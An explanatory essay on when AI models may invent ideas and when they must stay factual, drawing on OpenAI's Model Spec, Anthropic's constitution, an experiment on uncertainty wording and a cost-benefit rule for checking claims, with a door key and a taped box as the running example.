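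The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice, though some older examples may no longer apply. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. For invention, the difficult cases are requests that leave unclear whether the model may make things up.

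One of the new rules, which matters for robots, is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it is explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. By the same reasoning, if a user says "let's pretend the key has a blade," a model could write a story about cutting with it, but a robot shouldn't start prying at the key.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Mowshowitz points out that it is more about character than rules. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are claims that Claude puts forward as true. Brainstorming, persuasive writing and role play that the user has set up don't count as lying, and Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions". Mowshowitz,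 in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, counts them among the few exceptions to a strict personal rule of honesty, and gives playing a character or devil's advocate as examples.

Anthropic's approach looks more permissive about brainstorming than OpenAI's 2025 wording, but the practical difference may be small. In a list of wild ideas, "You could open the box with the key" is performative rather than sincere, but "The key in your photograph has a blade" can still be a sincere claim if the user would naturally take it as a description.

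These documents set out what the companies want, and models may fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow the Spec.

### Label the guesses and check before acting

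A sensible compromise is to let the model generate ideas freely, have it label its guesses, and require evidence before anyone acts on them. If a user asked about the taped box, the model might generate a dozen ideas and present three. It could recommend the toothed edge, suggest checking whether a nearby pen has a metal clip, and mention that the tape may peel off if the user warms it with a hairdryer. The user would know which of these ideas are based on something in the photograph.

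Labels only work if people pay attention to them. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubts such as the one in the title, participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, participants still accepted some wrong answers.

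A model can also label too many things as uncertain. If every line of an answer starts with "perhaps", the user can't tell the serious doubts from the routine ones. OpenAI suggests expressing uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does. Under that guideline, a model would warn the user that the jar might crack, but not that the key might be brass.

A model also shouldn't make a claim that the evidence already contradicts, even if it labels the claim as a guess. If the user has sent pictures of both sides of the key and the head is plainly solid, "the key may have a blade" is still a fabrication, despite the "may". A conjecture is useful only if the model has some reason for it and the user has a way to check it.

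Checking takes time, and a model that demands a test for everything would be tiresome. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal a false claim, *L* is the loss the user would then avoid, and *c* is the time and effort the check takes. Suppose a jar has a 2 per cent chance of cracking, a crack would take two hours to clear up, and reading the label would catch the problem nine times out of ten. The check then saves a little over two minutes on average (0.02 × 0.9 × 120 minutes). Reading the label takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even before we count the risk of a scald. Studying the key's teeth for five minutes is not worth it when the user can drag them across the tape to see whether they cut it.

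The weak point of this rule is *p*. A model that has invented a blade by mistake may put its chance of being wrong close to zero, and the rule would then not call for a check. This is a reason to give robots some fixed requirements that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as having the camera detect a part before the arm uses it. That would sometimes waste time on an obvious case, but it would stop the robot from trying to pry a blade out of a key that has none.

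A request may also leave it unclear whether the model is free to invent. "What could I do with this key?" might come from someone who is bored or someone who needs to open a parcel. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question, and usually to attempt an answer while stating their assumptions. With household objects, a model can often serve both people by suggesting playful uses while describing the key accurately. The bored user loses very little, since strange ideas don't need false facts, and the accurate description protects the other user, who may not realise that the suggestions are playful.

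A model's permission to invent can also change in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a user is writing a burglary story with a model, and the hero opens a crate with a blade hidden in a door key. The user then sends a photograph of a real key and asks, "Would that work on the box in my hall?" The permission to invent applied only to the story. The model should base its answer on the photograph, explain that this key has no hidden blade, and suggest trying the key's teeth on a corner of the tape.
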